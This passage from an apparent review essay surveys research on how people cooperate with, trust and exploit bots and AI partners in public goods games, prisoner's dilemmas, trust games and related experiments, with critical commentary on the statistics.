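The model assumes that the machines copy perfectly and immediately, and that the player does not pay for their contributions. It also counts only one player's earnings in each game, and every machine copies that player. In a real group, a machine has to choose whom to copy. In a group of two people and two machines with a multiplier of 1.5, each token returns 0.375 to every member. If both machines copy the same person, that person gets back 1.125 tokens for each one contributed. If each machine copies a different person, each person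 gets back only 0.75 per token and still loses by contributing.

#### An intermediate share of machines

In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) found that cooperation was highest when machines filled an intermediate share of a network. In the main version of their model, everyone has *k* neighbours and machines occupy random positions. The simulated people play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, in which cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*. They copy successful human neighbours but never machines. They occasionally choose at random, so if earnings did not matter, half of them would cooperate in the long run.

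With no machines, cooperation rises above half only if *b/c* is greater than *k*. When it is not, machines that reward cooperators and withhold help from defectors can push cooperation above half, provided that they fill more than this share of positions:

p* = ((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1)

If each player has four neighbours and the benefit is twice the cost, as it was in the 2020 experiment, the required share is one third. Machines that give nothing can also help, because they leave people with fewer human neighbours, which makes it easier for groups of cooperators to survive. But these machines would need to fill two thirds of the positions. The stingy bot in the middle of the line helped in a similar way.

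Too many machines separate people from one another, so defectors have fewer chances to copy successful cooperators, and cooperation drifts back towards 50%. In the main simulations, where the benefit was 3.5 times the cost, cooperation peaked when machines filled about 40–50% of positions. The best share depends on the payoffs, the network and what the machines do, and the model assumes that earnings only very slightly affect whom people copy, so this figure isn't a target for real groups. Fu and colleagues also simulated language-model agents in more varied networks and again found that cooperation peaked at an intermediate share of machines.

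#### When dependable machines reduce cooperation

In the threshold game modelled by Terrucha and colleagues, adding machines that always contribute has the same effect as making the group smaller and lowering its target. This usually led the simulated players to contribute less. But when five of six members had to contribute, adding many machines led the players to contribute more. With three machines, for example, only two of the three remaining players need to contribute, which makes success more likely and contributing more worthwhile. This result assumes that contributing costs only 10% of a player's money and that failure carries a 90% risk of losing everything.

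Cooperative bots can also reduce cooperation in games with no target. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a grid where each player had eight neighbours. When players nearly always copied higher earners, defectors next to the bots earned the most and others copied them, which broke up clusters of cooperators that would have survived without the bots. When earnings mattered little, players mostly copied whatever behaviour was common, and the bots increased cooperation because their own cooperation made it more common.

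Si and colleagues found an exception in which bots helped even when players cared a lot about earnings. Each bot cooperated with 90% probability and sometimes earned a high payoff when it defected, which led its neighbours to copy its 90% tendency to cooperate. A person who saw a bot profit from defecting would probably copy the defection instead, so this exception may not apply to people.

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, compared machines that helped everyone with machines that helped only cooperators. Helping everyone worked better when earnings had little influence on players' choices, and helping only cooperators worked better when earnings had a strong influence. The main version of the model assumes that the machines recognize perfectly who will cooperate. It also lets people copy the machines that help everyone but not the selective ones, so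 the selective ones can affect cooperation only by changing how much people earn from it.

These models give different results for always-cooperating machines largely because they are based on different assumptions about whether people copy the machines. The 2020 experiment gives some evidence that people don't copy them much. Participants did not know that the always-cooperating bots were machines and could have imitated them as they would a person, but cooperation still declined. However, each person had only one such neighbour, and the effect might be larger if half of their neighbours were bots.

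In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out that such models usually treat machines as independent, although one company may control many of them. A company could change all its machines' behaviour at once, so people who had adapted to cooperative machines might suddenly face selfish ones.

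## One AI among three people, and groups of supposed machines

In the network experiments, most participants did not know some of their neighbours were bots, so their attitudes to machines could not affect how much they gave. When Mutzner and colleagues labelled the one bot in each group as either an AI or a person, people contributed about the same under either label. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) used a similar game and found that people contributed clearly less when they believed all three partners were machines. A likely reason for the difference is that contributions to a mixed group still benefit other people.

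### Three people and one bot

Mutzner and colleagues analyzed data from 236 people in about 80 groups. In all six conditions, people gave roughly 40–50 of their 100 tokens at the start and 30–40 by the tenth round. The researchers had predicted that people would contribute less alongside an AI, and that a bot that always gave everything would raise people's contributions while one that gave nothing would lower them.

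In Mutzner and colleagues' regression, someone who had given 10 tokens more than another person in one round gave 2.8 more in the next, and someone whose partners had given 10 more on average gave 1.4 more. Contributions also fell by about 0.6 tokens a round. With these influences held constant, people gave 0.4 tokens less beside an "AI" than beside a "human". The 90% interval ran from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more, which rules out a difference of 5 tokens in either direction (p = 0.012 and p = 0.004).

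The real uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests. If the label makes people give less, they also start the next round from a lower level, and the regression counts that part of the shortfall as habit. By the regression's weights, a steady label effect of 1 token would grow to about 1.6 tokens in actual contributions, so people might have given up to about 6 tokens less beside an AI. The regression also treats members of the same group as independent, although they respond to one another, which probably makes the interval too narrow. When Mutzner and colleagues left out the people who doubted the description of their group, the estimated shortfall beside an AI was larger, though still not significant. They claim equivalence only for the full sample.

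Mutzner and colleagues also conclude that people responded to others' contributions in the same way under both labels, but the evidence is weak. For each extra token the others had given on average, people gave 0.14 tokens more in the AI groups and 0.12 more in the human groups. The 95% interval for the difference is so wide that the response in the human groups could have been anything from zero to 0.25.

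### What one generous bot could have done

The bot's strategy seemed to matter as little as its label. Compared with people grouped with the bot that gave everything, those grouped with the bot that matched the group's average gave 2.8 fewer tokens (95% interval: 8.2 fewer to 2.6 more), and those grouped with the bot that gave nothing gave 1.1 more (4.5 fewer to 6.7 more). But these estimates probably leave out the main way a bot could have influenced people.

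After each round, people saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what each member had given. They could respond to the bot only through the total, and the regression holds the others' previous contributions constant. Mutzner and colleagues do not say exactly whose contributions this variable covers, but it very likely includes the bot's, because participants never saw a total without the bot. The results also suggest this. In the raw averages, people gave slightly more with the generous bot than with the free-riding one, but the regression reverses that order. This would be expected if the generous bot raised the others' average and people responded to that, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

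If the variable includes the bot, the regression compares people who saw similar totals but had different bots in their groups. These people could not tell the bots apart, so there is little reason to expect a difference.

The published weights give a rough idea of the effect that the comparison misses. Suppose that a bot gives 100 tokens each round instead of the 40 that a typical person gives. The average contribution of a person's three partners rises by 20 tokens, so that person gives 0.14 × 20 = 2.8 tokens more in the next round. Habit then raises their later contributions further, and so do the increases by the other two people. If Δ is the eventual increase per person, then

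Δ = 0.14 × (60 + 2Δ)/3 + 0.28Δ

which gives Δ ≈ 4.5 tokens. Almost all of this increase arrives within four rounds. With the lowest and highest plausible values for the response to others (0.04 and 0.24), the increase would be about 1 or 9 tokens.

If three people each contribute 4.5 more tokens, they add about 13 tokens to the pot, compared with the 60 extra tokens from the bot. So even if people do respond to a generous bot, most of the benefit comes from what the bot contributes.

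The study was too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. The intervals for the bots' strategies extend about 5.5 tokens either way, so a true effect of 4.5 tokens would reach statistical significance only a little more than a third of the time. The results therefore don't show that a generous AI has no influence on people. Comparing the average contributions of people grouped with each bot, without adjusting for earlier rounds, would capture the whole effect but require many more groups.

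*Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) also provides evidence that people respond to what programmed players give. Some players in its networks of 24 were artificial and gave either everything or nothing. The people generally behaved like conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more.

### Views of the norm and a final choice

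When Mutzner and colleagues asked about norms after the game, they again found almost no difference between the labels. On the four-point scale of social appropriateness, the average rating was 1.3 for contributing nothing, 2.4 for 25 tokens, 3.2 for 50, and about 3.45 for both 75 and 100. People therefore considered giving half nearly as appropriate as giving everything. The median guess about what others had given was 40.8 tokens, close to the true figure of 41.0, and the median belief about what others expected people to give was 45.6.

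The rating task did not specify whether the contributor was a person or an AI. It could therefore show that people in both kinds of group had similar views about contributing in general, but not whether they thought an AI should give more than a person or that people owed less to an AI.

Participants could know little about the AI. In follow-up questions, most people in the AI groups said they thought it had contributed to the group's success, although in about a third of those groups it had contributed nothing. They saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. People in the AI groups were slightly less likely to agree that they had adjusted their behaviour to the group's expectations (p = 0.031), but there were several such questions, so one result like this could easily arise by chance.

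Each participant then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with another group member, whose cooperative reply was in fact simulated. About half of people in the human groups cooperated, compared with about two thirds of those who had played with an AI that matched the group's average. Only about 10–20% of participants defected while expecting their partner to cooperate, although experiments with pairs have found that people exploit cooperative machines.

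Mutzner and colleagues used this game to test whether norms from the group persisted, and found no difference between the labels. With 236 yes-or-no choices, however, the difference in cooperation would have to be about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. People who had contributed more in the group were more likely to cooperate afterwards, but generous people would probably do both even if no norm had carried over. By contrast, *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes experiments by other researchers in which people became less willing to punish an unfair person after they had met an unfair algorithm.

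The design also does not rule out the explanation Burton-Chellew and Guérin favour, that players were learning how to earn more. Mutzner and colleagues showed people both what others gave and what they themselves earned, which makes learning hard to separate from conditional cooperation. Strømland and colleagues point out that in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, contributions rose even when people knew their partners were computers. If people play similarly beside humans and AIs because they misunderstand the game in both cases, their behaviour is equivalent but does not come from social norms.

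### Why the title now says "bounded"

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, was titled *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* and concluded that cooperative norms "extend seamlessly to artificial partners". The August version adds "Bounded" to the front of the title and limits the conclusion to the conditions tested: people formed the majority, nobody could communicate or punish, and players saw only the group's total. Mutzner and colleagues claim that people followed the same patterns of contribution under either label, to within 5 tokens. They no longer suggest that people would react the same way if they could see what the AI did, and they state that people need not regard an AI as a moral equal or trust it as much as they trust a person.

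They also distinguish following a norm from enforcing it, since their participants had no way to enforce one. Makovi and colleagues' experiment covers several of the missing conditions.

### Groups made up of supposed machines

Makovi and colleagues had 1,988 people play 20 rounds in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the tokens put into the pot by 1.6. Every group was made up entirely of people. Players in some groups knew this, while in others each player believed the other three were "computer programs that make decisions".

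| What players could see or do | How much less people gave with supposed machines, out of 20 tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See each contribution and reward players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See each contribution and punish players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See each contribution and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

When people in Makovi and colleagues' study saw only the total, the machine penalty was 12–20% of their tokens. The same penalty in Mutzner and colleagues' game would be 12–20 tokens, which is far too large to be consistent with their data. Part of the penalty in Makovi and colleagues' study may come from people reacting to one another's lower giving, because the supposed machines were people who also thought they were playing with machines and gave less too. The study also recruited people for different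 conditions on different days, which is less reliable than random assignment, although a penalty appeared in four of the five conditions.

Seeing individual contributions did not clearly change the penalty, so the lack of that information in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment is probably not enough to explain why the label made so little difference there.

The number of machines seems to matter more. Makovi and colleagues told players in some additional groups that only one or two of their partners were machines, and these players gave as much as players in all-human groups. If giving fell in proportion to the number of machines, they should have given about 1.6 tokens less. This part of the study was exploratory, but it agrees with Mutzner and colleagues' result, which is less decisive by itself because a proportional drop for one AI among three partners would be only about 4–7 tokens out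 of 100.

One explanation is that people care who benefits. In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, as in Shirado and Christakis's network game, anyone who withheld money from the machine also had to withhold it from other people. In a group of supposed machines, a contribution seems to benefit no other person.

People do give less to machines when they can single them out. In a one-shot experiment in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, participants were less likely to help a bot than a person, even when another person could reward them for helping. They were also less likely to help a bot with a good reputation than a person with one. Members of a mixed group might well treat an AI differently if they could see what it gave and reward or punish it individually. Neither Mutzner and colleagues nor Makovi and colleagues tested this, because the groups with only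 one or two supposed machines saw only the total.

Attitudes may also have changed between the two experiments. Makovi and colleagues finished collecting data on November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The term "computer program" may also make people think of something simpler than "AI" does today.

### Rewards and punishments

In the conditions with rewards or punishments, a player could pay 4 tokens after each round to give another player 12 or to take 12 away. Someone who contributes all 20 tokens gets back 8 from their own contribution and so loses 12, the same amount as one reward or punishment. A single partner who reliably rewarded full contributions would therefore remove the financial reason to keep the tokens.

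Rewards and punishments each raised contributions but did not remove the machine penalty. People with supposedly human partners used 73% of their opportunities to reward, compared with 47% for people with supposed machines. Punishment was rare under either label, at 2–4% of opportunities.

When players could both reward and punish, the gap in contributions between people with supposed machines and people with supposed humans disappeared. People with supposed machines gave 1.8 tokens more than when players could do only one or the other (p = 0.025), while people with supposed humans gave about 1 token less (p = 0.170). Roughly a third of the narrowing may thus have come from lower contributions by people with supposed humans. The advantage of having both options is also less certain over punishment alone than over rewards alone. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives p ≈ 0.08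 for the difference between the gap with punishment alone and the gap with both.

Makovi and colleagues offer an explanation they found only after looking at the data. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if to test whether the rewards would continue, while people with supposedly human partners kept their contributions steady. Once punishment was also possible, people stopped testing the machines. This must have been mostly due to the threat of punishment, since players hardly ever punished.

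Players earned the most with rewards alone, even though this did not eliminate the penalty. Each reward costs the giver 4 tokens and gives the recipient 12, so players who exchange rewards gain even if contributions stay the same. Average bonuses were $4.21 with rewards alone, $3.83 with both rewards and punishment, $3.05 with punishment alone and $2.95 when players could only see one another's contributions. These averages combine groups with both labels. An organisation that wants a productive mixed team might reasonably choose rewards alone and accept that people cooperate somewhat less with machines.

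Makovi and colleagues used only one set of costs and payoffs, and the effects of punishment depend heavily on such details. Rand and colleagues (2026) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 people in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*. Allowing punishment made groups anywhere from 43% better off to 44% worse off, depending on the condition. With a smaller fine or larger groups, the combination of rewards and punishments might not close the gap.

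### Whether people think the norm applies

People may also give less to machines because they are unsure whether anyone expects them to cooperate. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* tested this with a game in which a Helper chose whether to split money equally with a Beneficiary who had none. If the Helper did not share, a Punisher could give up a quarter of their own money to make the Helper lose half of theirs. A Trustor then learned what the Helper or the Punisher had done and decided how much money to send that player. The experimenters tripled this money, and the recipient chose how much to return.

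When the Beneficiary was human, 86% of people shared, compared with 59% when the Beneficiary was a bot. People also gained less by sharing with a bot. Trustors sent 54 percentage points more of their money to a Helper who had shared with a person than to one who had not, but only 36 points more when the Beneficiary was a bot, mostly because they were more lenient towards Helpers who refused to share with bots. Punishers were also more lenient, punishing 48% of people who had not shared with a person but only 27% of those who had not shared with a bot. Punishing someone for refusing to share with a bot increased trust in the Punisher by only 5 points, compared with 21 when the Beneficiary was human.

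When Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues asked Helpers for their reasons, 47% mentioned principles such as morality in the all-human game, but only 21% did when the Beneficiary was a bot. In another study, Trustors put more trust in Helpers who had shared than in those who had not. This difference grew with the percentage of people Trustors thought agreed that Helpers should share, by about 2.6 points for every 10-point increase. The trust decisions in that study were hypothetical, and the link with perceived agreement was only a correlation.

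Two further experiments tested whether telling Trustors about the agreement would change how much they trusted others. In the first, people who had played about a year earlier learned that 93% of participants in a similar study thought Helpers should share. The extra trust that bots earned by sharing with people rose from 44 to 55 points, but the extra trust that people earned by sharing with bots did not change significantly. In the second, new and returning participants learned only that a majority thought Helpers should share. This time, the extra trust that people earned by sharing with bots rose from 37 to 46 points, with no clear increase for bots that shared with people.

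These results are weaker evidence of an effect than p-values of 0.003 and 0.009 would normally be. Besides the inconsistency, the analysis included only participants who believed the message. In the second experiment, this excluded about 22% of those who saw the message but no one in the comparison groups. People who believed that most others favour sharing with bots may already have been more inclined to reward such sharing.

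Uncertainty about norms could nevertheless explain the pattern in the public goods games. The usual expectation that members should contribute still applies when the group includes two other people, but a person grouped with three machines may doubt that anyone holds that expectation.

### Bots that punish

People seem to accept bots that enforce norms. In the game with Helpers and Punishers, bots that punished a person for refusing to share earned 19 points of extra trust, compared with 21 for people who did the same. Participants also punished bots that refused to share with people nearly as often as they punished people who refused (42% against 48%, not a significant difference).

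*Simple bots breed social punishment in humans* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) used a mathematical model and simulations, with no human participants, to study whether people would start punishing because bots do. Pairs of simulated players first choose whether to give up some of their payoff to help each other, and then whether to give up some to punish each other. Some players cooperate and punish defectors, some defect and punish cooperators, and others cooperate or defect without punishing anyone. The bots always cooperate and punish defectors. Everyone else copies other players, including bots, and is more likely to copy those with higher payoffs.

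If helping costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, the payoffs imply that a cooperator who never punishes earns more than a defector who never punishes only if

(share of players who punish defectors) − (share who punish cooperators) > r/β

where r = c/(b − c) and β is the fine, measured relative to what each of two cooperators earns. Shen and colleagues set β at 0.3. If the benefit is eleven times the cost, r is 0.1, and punishers of defectors must outnumber punishers of cooperators by more than a third of the population. If the benefit is only twice the cost, as in Shirado and Christakis's network game, r is 1, and cooperation doesn't pay even if everyone punishes defectors. Shen and colleagues found that the share of bots needed rises with r. The bots could still succeed at high values of r if they held the best-connected positions or if players tended to copy the majority.

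The bots also solve a problem that usually undermines punishment. Punishing reduces a player's earnings, so cooperators who don't punish earn more than punishers as long as there are defectors. Once the defectors are gone, both kinds of cooperator earn the same and are equally likely to copy each other. But bots never copy anyone, so the players who meet them gradually become punishers, until punishers take over.

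This last step is unlikely to work with people. The simulated players copy one another's rules directly, including rules that nobody is currently using. When everyone cooperates, a person cannot see which partners would have punished a defector, so they cannot imitate them. Makovi and colleagues' participants met free-riders but punished at no more than about 4% of their opportunities, and bots that punished every free-rider would have made punishment far more visible. An experiment with such bots would show whether people join in or leave the cost of punishing to the machines.

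## Taking advantage of machines that cooperate

People paired with a cooperative machine can take advantage of it without making any other player worse off, whereas in a mixed group, keeping money from a machine usually means keeping it from other people too. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found in *Algorithm exploitation* that many people do take advantage of a machine partner. Their participants expected an AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, but were less likely to cooperate with the AI than with a person when they could earn more by defecting. Later experiments have mostly found smaller gaps, and some have found none.

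### The games and the gap

Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 1,975 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They told each participant whether the partner was an anonymous person or an AI. Everyone played one game once, so nobody could retaliate or build a reputation. In the first four experiments, the instructions described the AI as developed to reason similarly to people. The AI cooperated with the same probability as human players in the same role, so on average only the label differed.

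Those experiments used four standard games, in which each point was worth 2 cents:

- In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate. If the first player cooperates, the second chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 70 points each and two defectors get 30. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 100 and leaves the cooperator nothing.
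- Chicken is similar, but two defectors get nothing and a lone cooperator gets 20, so cooperating is the best response to a defector.
- In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 each. A defector always gets 50 and a lone cooperator gets nothing, so cooperating is the best response to a cooperator.

| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
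|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Karpus and colleagues considered distrust and exploitation as two reasons why people might cooperate less with machines. The expectations in the table are evidence against distrust, since none of the differences between human and AI partners was statistically significant.

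The second players in the Trust game provide the clearest evidence of exploitation. They already knew that their partner had cooperated, so they risked nothing by cooperating themselves. Three quarters of them shared the money with a person, but only a third did so with an AI.

In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, players had to choose without knowing what their partner would do. Among players who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%. Players were about equally confident in their predictions for both kinds of partner, so doubts about whether the AI would cooperate don't explain the gap.

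The evidence from these two games is weaker than it looks because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The p-values for overall cooperation were 0.028 and 0.025. Two-sided tests would give about 0.055 and 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The result for second players in the Trust game is strong enough to be significant with either test.

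### Taking advantage of kindness

The first player in the Trust game may cooperate only because they hope to earn 70 points instead of 30, so the second player might not see the move as generous. To remove this doubt, Karpus and colleagues designed a new game called Reciprocity, in which one move can only be explained by kindness.

1. The first player either ends the game or continues.
2. If the first player continues, the second player either ends the game or continues. The second player cannot earn more by continuing than by ending it, and risks getting nothing.
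3. If both have continued, the first player either splits four stars equally or keeps them all. Each star is worth 50 cents.

First players continued 86% of the time with a person and 91% of the time with an AI. Continuing makes sense only for someone who expects the partner to be kind, so these choices show what people expected without anyone having to ask them. When the partner had been kind, 43% of first players (21 of 49) split the stars with a person, but only 22% (11 of 51) with an AI. The gap is smaller than in the Trust game, partly because most people took advantage of human kindness too.

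### Why people gave less back

Karpus and colleagues included the Stag Hunt to find out whether people simply want to beat machines. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points and leaves the cooperator with nothing, but would have earned 100 by cooperating. Among players who expected cooperation, 98% cooperated with a person and 91% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute the difference to lower confidence that the AI would cooperate. This rules out a strong desire to win, but not a mild one. Someone might enjoy beating a machine when it also earns them more points, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma, but not enough to give up 50 points for it.

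They also rejected the idea that people treat machines like members of a rival group. Earlier research had found that people cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, but here people did not expect less cooperation from machines. They also found no evidence that people deliberate more and rely less on intuition when they face a machine than when they face a person.

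Two explanations remain. People may dislike unequal outcomes with other people but not mind them with machines. Or they may see cooperation as a sacrifice that each side makes for the other. On this view, a machine that cooperates only does what its programming or training led it to do, without resisting temptation as a person would, so there is no sacrifice to repay. The University of Turku's *Are you willing to steal from a robot?* describes research that may fit the second explanation: people might act less morally when they deal with a robot that cannot learn from its errors.

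First players in the Reciprocity game who kept all four stars also felt much less guilty if their partner was an AI (p = 0.0003). In the standard games, people who cooperated with an AI were more likely to give selfish reasons, while people who cooperated with a person more often mentioned mutual interests. People can therefore cooperate equally with AIs and humans, as in the Stag Hunt, but from different motives.

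### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the earlier study. Japanese second players in the Trust game cooperated with 66% of people and 56% of AIs. In the United States, the figures were 75% and 34%. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated about equally with people (41%) and AIs (42%).

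The data from Karpus, Shirai and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that people in Japan do not exploit machines. The researchers combined the second players in the Trust game with the people in the prisoner's dilemma who expected cooperation. Of these, 69% cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI. The difference was not significant, but the 95% interval includes a drop from 69% to about 48%. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States (p = 0.008), although it comes mainly from the Trust game.

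Timing could also explain part of the difference between the countries. The Japanese sessions took place in mid-2021, during the pandemic, and the American ones were earlier. When Karpus and colleagues repeated Chicken during the pandemic for their first paper, people cooperated more than before. But people still took advantage of the AI in the new sessions of the Trust game, so the pandemic probably does not account for the whole difference.

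Guilt followed the same pattern as behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had taken advantage of an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Japanese participants also reported more anger and disappointment, which might mean only that they used the scale differently. But they felt about as bad after exploiting an AI as after exploiting a person, while Americans felt bad only about exploiting people.

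LMU Munich's *Cultural differences in exploitation of artificial agents* offers guilt as an explanation for the difference between the countries. This is plausible but hard to test with these data. The researchers asked about feelings after the game and compared people who had defected, so the comparison left out anyone who cooperated because they expected to feel guilty.

### Who receives the machine's earnings

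Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies for *Social preferences toward humans and machines* (2024). They found that some experimenters paid the machine's earnings to a person and others paid them to nobody. What the experimenters told participants varied just as much.

Von Schenk and colleagues then compared these arrangements in an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants cared much more about a machine's earnings, and reciprocated more, when they knew that another person would receive the money than when they knew that nobody would. Participants who were told nothing about who would receive the money showed little concern for the machine. After comparing these participants' survey answers with those of 150 people in a follow-up study, the researchers concluded that people believe whatever suits them about where the money goes. For example,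 someone who wants to keep more can assume that nobody else loses money as a result.

Many measurements of the machine penalty may therefore depend on what the instructions left out. Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this in their four replication experiments by telling half the participants that the AI earned money for an institution it represented. People still took advantage of the AI in the Trust game. But participants may not have cared whether an institution earned money, since it is not an identifiable person.

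An experiment at Universitat Jaume I in Spain had an artificial agent play on behalf of a real person. In *Exploiting the machine* (2025), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues report that people cooperated as readily with the agent as with another person in a single prisoner's dilemma. When the same partners played a fixed number of rounds, people cooperated less with the agent. They were also more likely to defect against the agent than against a person when they expected their partner to cooperate, even though the agent was playing for someone else.

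The single-game result suggests that a human beneficiary can remove the gap that Karpus and colleagues found, although the two experiments also differed in participants, country and instructions. The repeated games show that a beneficiary isn't always enough to remove it. Perhaps people worry less about offending a machine over several rounds, or think it less likely to retaliate.

### The average penalty

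Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, combined 146 studies in which people dealt with one partner, either a human or a machine that performed just as well. They measured the difference in people's responses to humans and machines as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Negative values mean people showed less of the behaviour with a machine.

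| Behaviour | Average gap (*g*) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping or giving to the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral acts, intentions and guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Taking a risk by trusting the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

With a gap of −0.65, about 74% of people facing a human give more than the average person facing a machine. With a gap of −0.09, about 53% do, which is close to the 50% expected with no gap. Zhou and colleagues' Bayesian analysis favoured no difference in strategic choices by about four to one.

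The machine penalty therefore varies between games. It is large when people can only give, as in a dictator game, where one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. Lower offers to AI players in bargaining are consistent with this. The penalty is small on average in strategic games, where cooperating can also serve a person's own interests. Karpus and colleagues found a similar contrast in their experiments, where people cooperated freely with machines when they expected to profit from it, in the Stag Hunt and as first players in the Trust game.

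By this measure, the gap among second players in the Trust game is exceptionally large, at about −1.0 after a standard conversion, compared with about −0.3 for the prisoner's dilemma. The Trust result is therefore a poor guide to how people treat machines in general, but it may be a good guide to what happens when a machine has already made its choice and the person decides last.

The studies of giving agreed with one another fairly well. Zhou and colleagues estimated that about 22% of the variation in these studies' results reflected real differences, and the rest was chance. For studies of strategic choices, the estimate was 32%. Both percentages are rough because there were so few studies of each kind. The literature search ended in February 2024, so the averages include little evidence on recent language models.

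Karpus and colleagues introduced the problem with the example of a self-driving car, so driving is a practical test of it. *To cooperate or not to cooperate* (2026) combined 27 samples totaling 5,778 people and found that people drove less cooperatively around autonomous vehicles than around human drivers (*g* = −0.19, 95% interval −0.31 to −0.07). More recent studies found more cooperation. Drivers may be getting used to these vehicles, but changes in how researchers ran the studies could also explain the trend.

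In some newer experiments, people also start out cooperating with AI agents about as much as with other people. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), Anwar and Georgalos had 126 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. At first, they cooperated about as much as pairs of people had in an earlier experiment, although the chatbot could talk to them, which may have increased cooperation.

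How people treat a machine can also depend on the gender assigned to it. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi and colleagues (2025) gave 402 people partners labelled as human or AI and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. People were more likely to exploit AI partners labelled female, and to distrust AI partners labelled male, than humans with the same labels.

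### What people expect of language models

The AI in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues was a simple program with a vague description, and people may expect different behavior from a language model they have used.

Barak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. They used a guessing game called a beauty contest, in which the winner is whoever comes closest to a certain fraction of the average guess. If the fraction is two thirds and everyone guesses 50, the best guess is about 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess falls to 22, then to 15, and so on towards zero. A player should choose zero only if they expect the others to follow this reasoning nearly to its end.

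People who played against both humans and language models chose lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose zero. People who were good at strategic reasoning accounted for most of the difference. When Barak and colleagues asked for reasons, 6 of the 11 people who had chosen zero against the models said the models could reason their way to zero. Another 4 expected the models to cooperate, because if everyone chooses zero, everyone shares the prize.

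Eleven people are too few to show how common either belief is, but their answers show that some people expect language models to be both clever and cooperative. In the beauty contest, this expectation leads people to cooperate too, since nobody gains by choosing another number when everyone else chooses zero. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player who expected a model to cooperate could take advantage of it by defecting.

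### A group in which honest bots met more deception

Researchers in Toulouse tested whether people cooperate less as the bots around them cooperate more. They had 115 people play a rating game, each in a group with four bots, but let them believe that the other players were human. Each group explored a grid of 225 cells with hidden values from 0 to 99. In each of 20 rounds, every player opened three cells, added their values to their own score and gave each cell zero to five stars. Cells with a larger share of the stars then appeared darker on a map that everyone could see.

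Honest ratings help the whole group find valuable cells. But pay depended on rank, with €20 for first place, €15 for second and €10 for the rest, so honest ratings also help a player's rivals. Cooperative bots gave more stars to better cells, and deceptive bots gave more stars to worse ones. Between zero and four of the bots were cooperative, and the rest were deceptive.

As the number of cooperative bots rose, people became more deceptive. Their average scores also rose, from 31% of the maximum among four deceptive bots to 56% among four cooperative ones. The incentives probably explain the increase in deception. Honest bots keep the map useful whatever one person does, so that person can mislead the others and still benefit from their ratings. When the bots are deceptive, a person's own honest stars may be the best way to find a good cell again.

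People were, however, most honest with another kind of bot, which rated only cells worth more than 50 and kept returning to the best ones it had found. The researchers think people followed the pattern set by these bots. But bots that have stopped exploring are also hard to mislead, so people may have had less to gain from lying.

The researchers also ran groups of five people. These groups scored about as badly as people placed with mostly deceptive bots, but their mix of honest and deceptive players resembled that of people placed with four cooperative bots. If people deceive only when the map is reliable, the all-human groups should have been more honest. However, these groups played in separate sessions and their participants were younger, so the comparison is less exact.

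Only 10 people played in each of the two most extreme conditions and 15 in each of the three between them, so the trend needs a larger test. The participants thought they were playing with people, so they were responding to the machines' strategy, and the result does not show whether they would have treated known machines worse. The effect may also depend on competition for rank, since always-cooperating bots had no such effect in Shirado and Christakis's public goods network, where players did not compete for rank.

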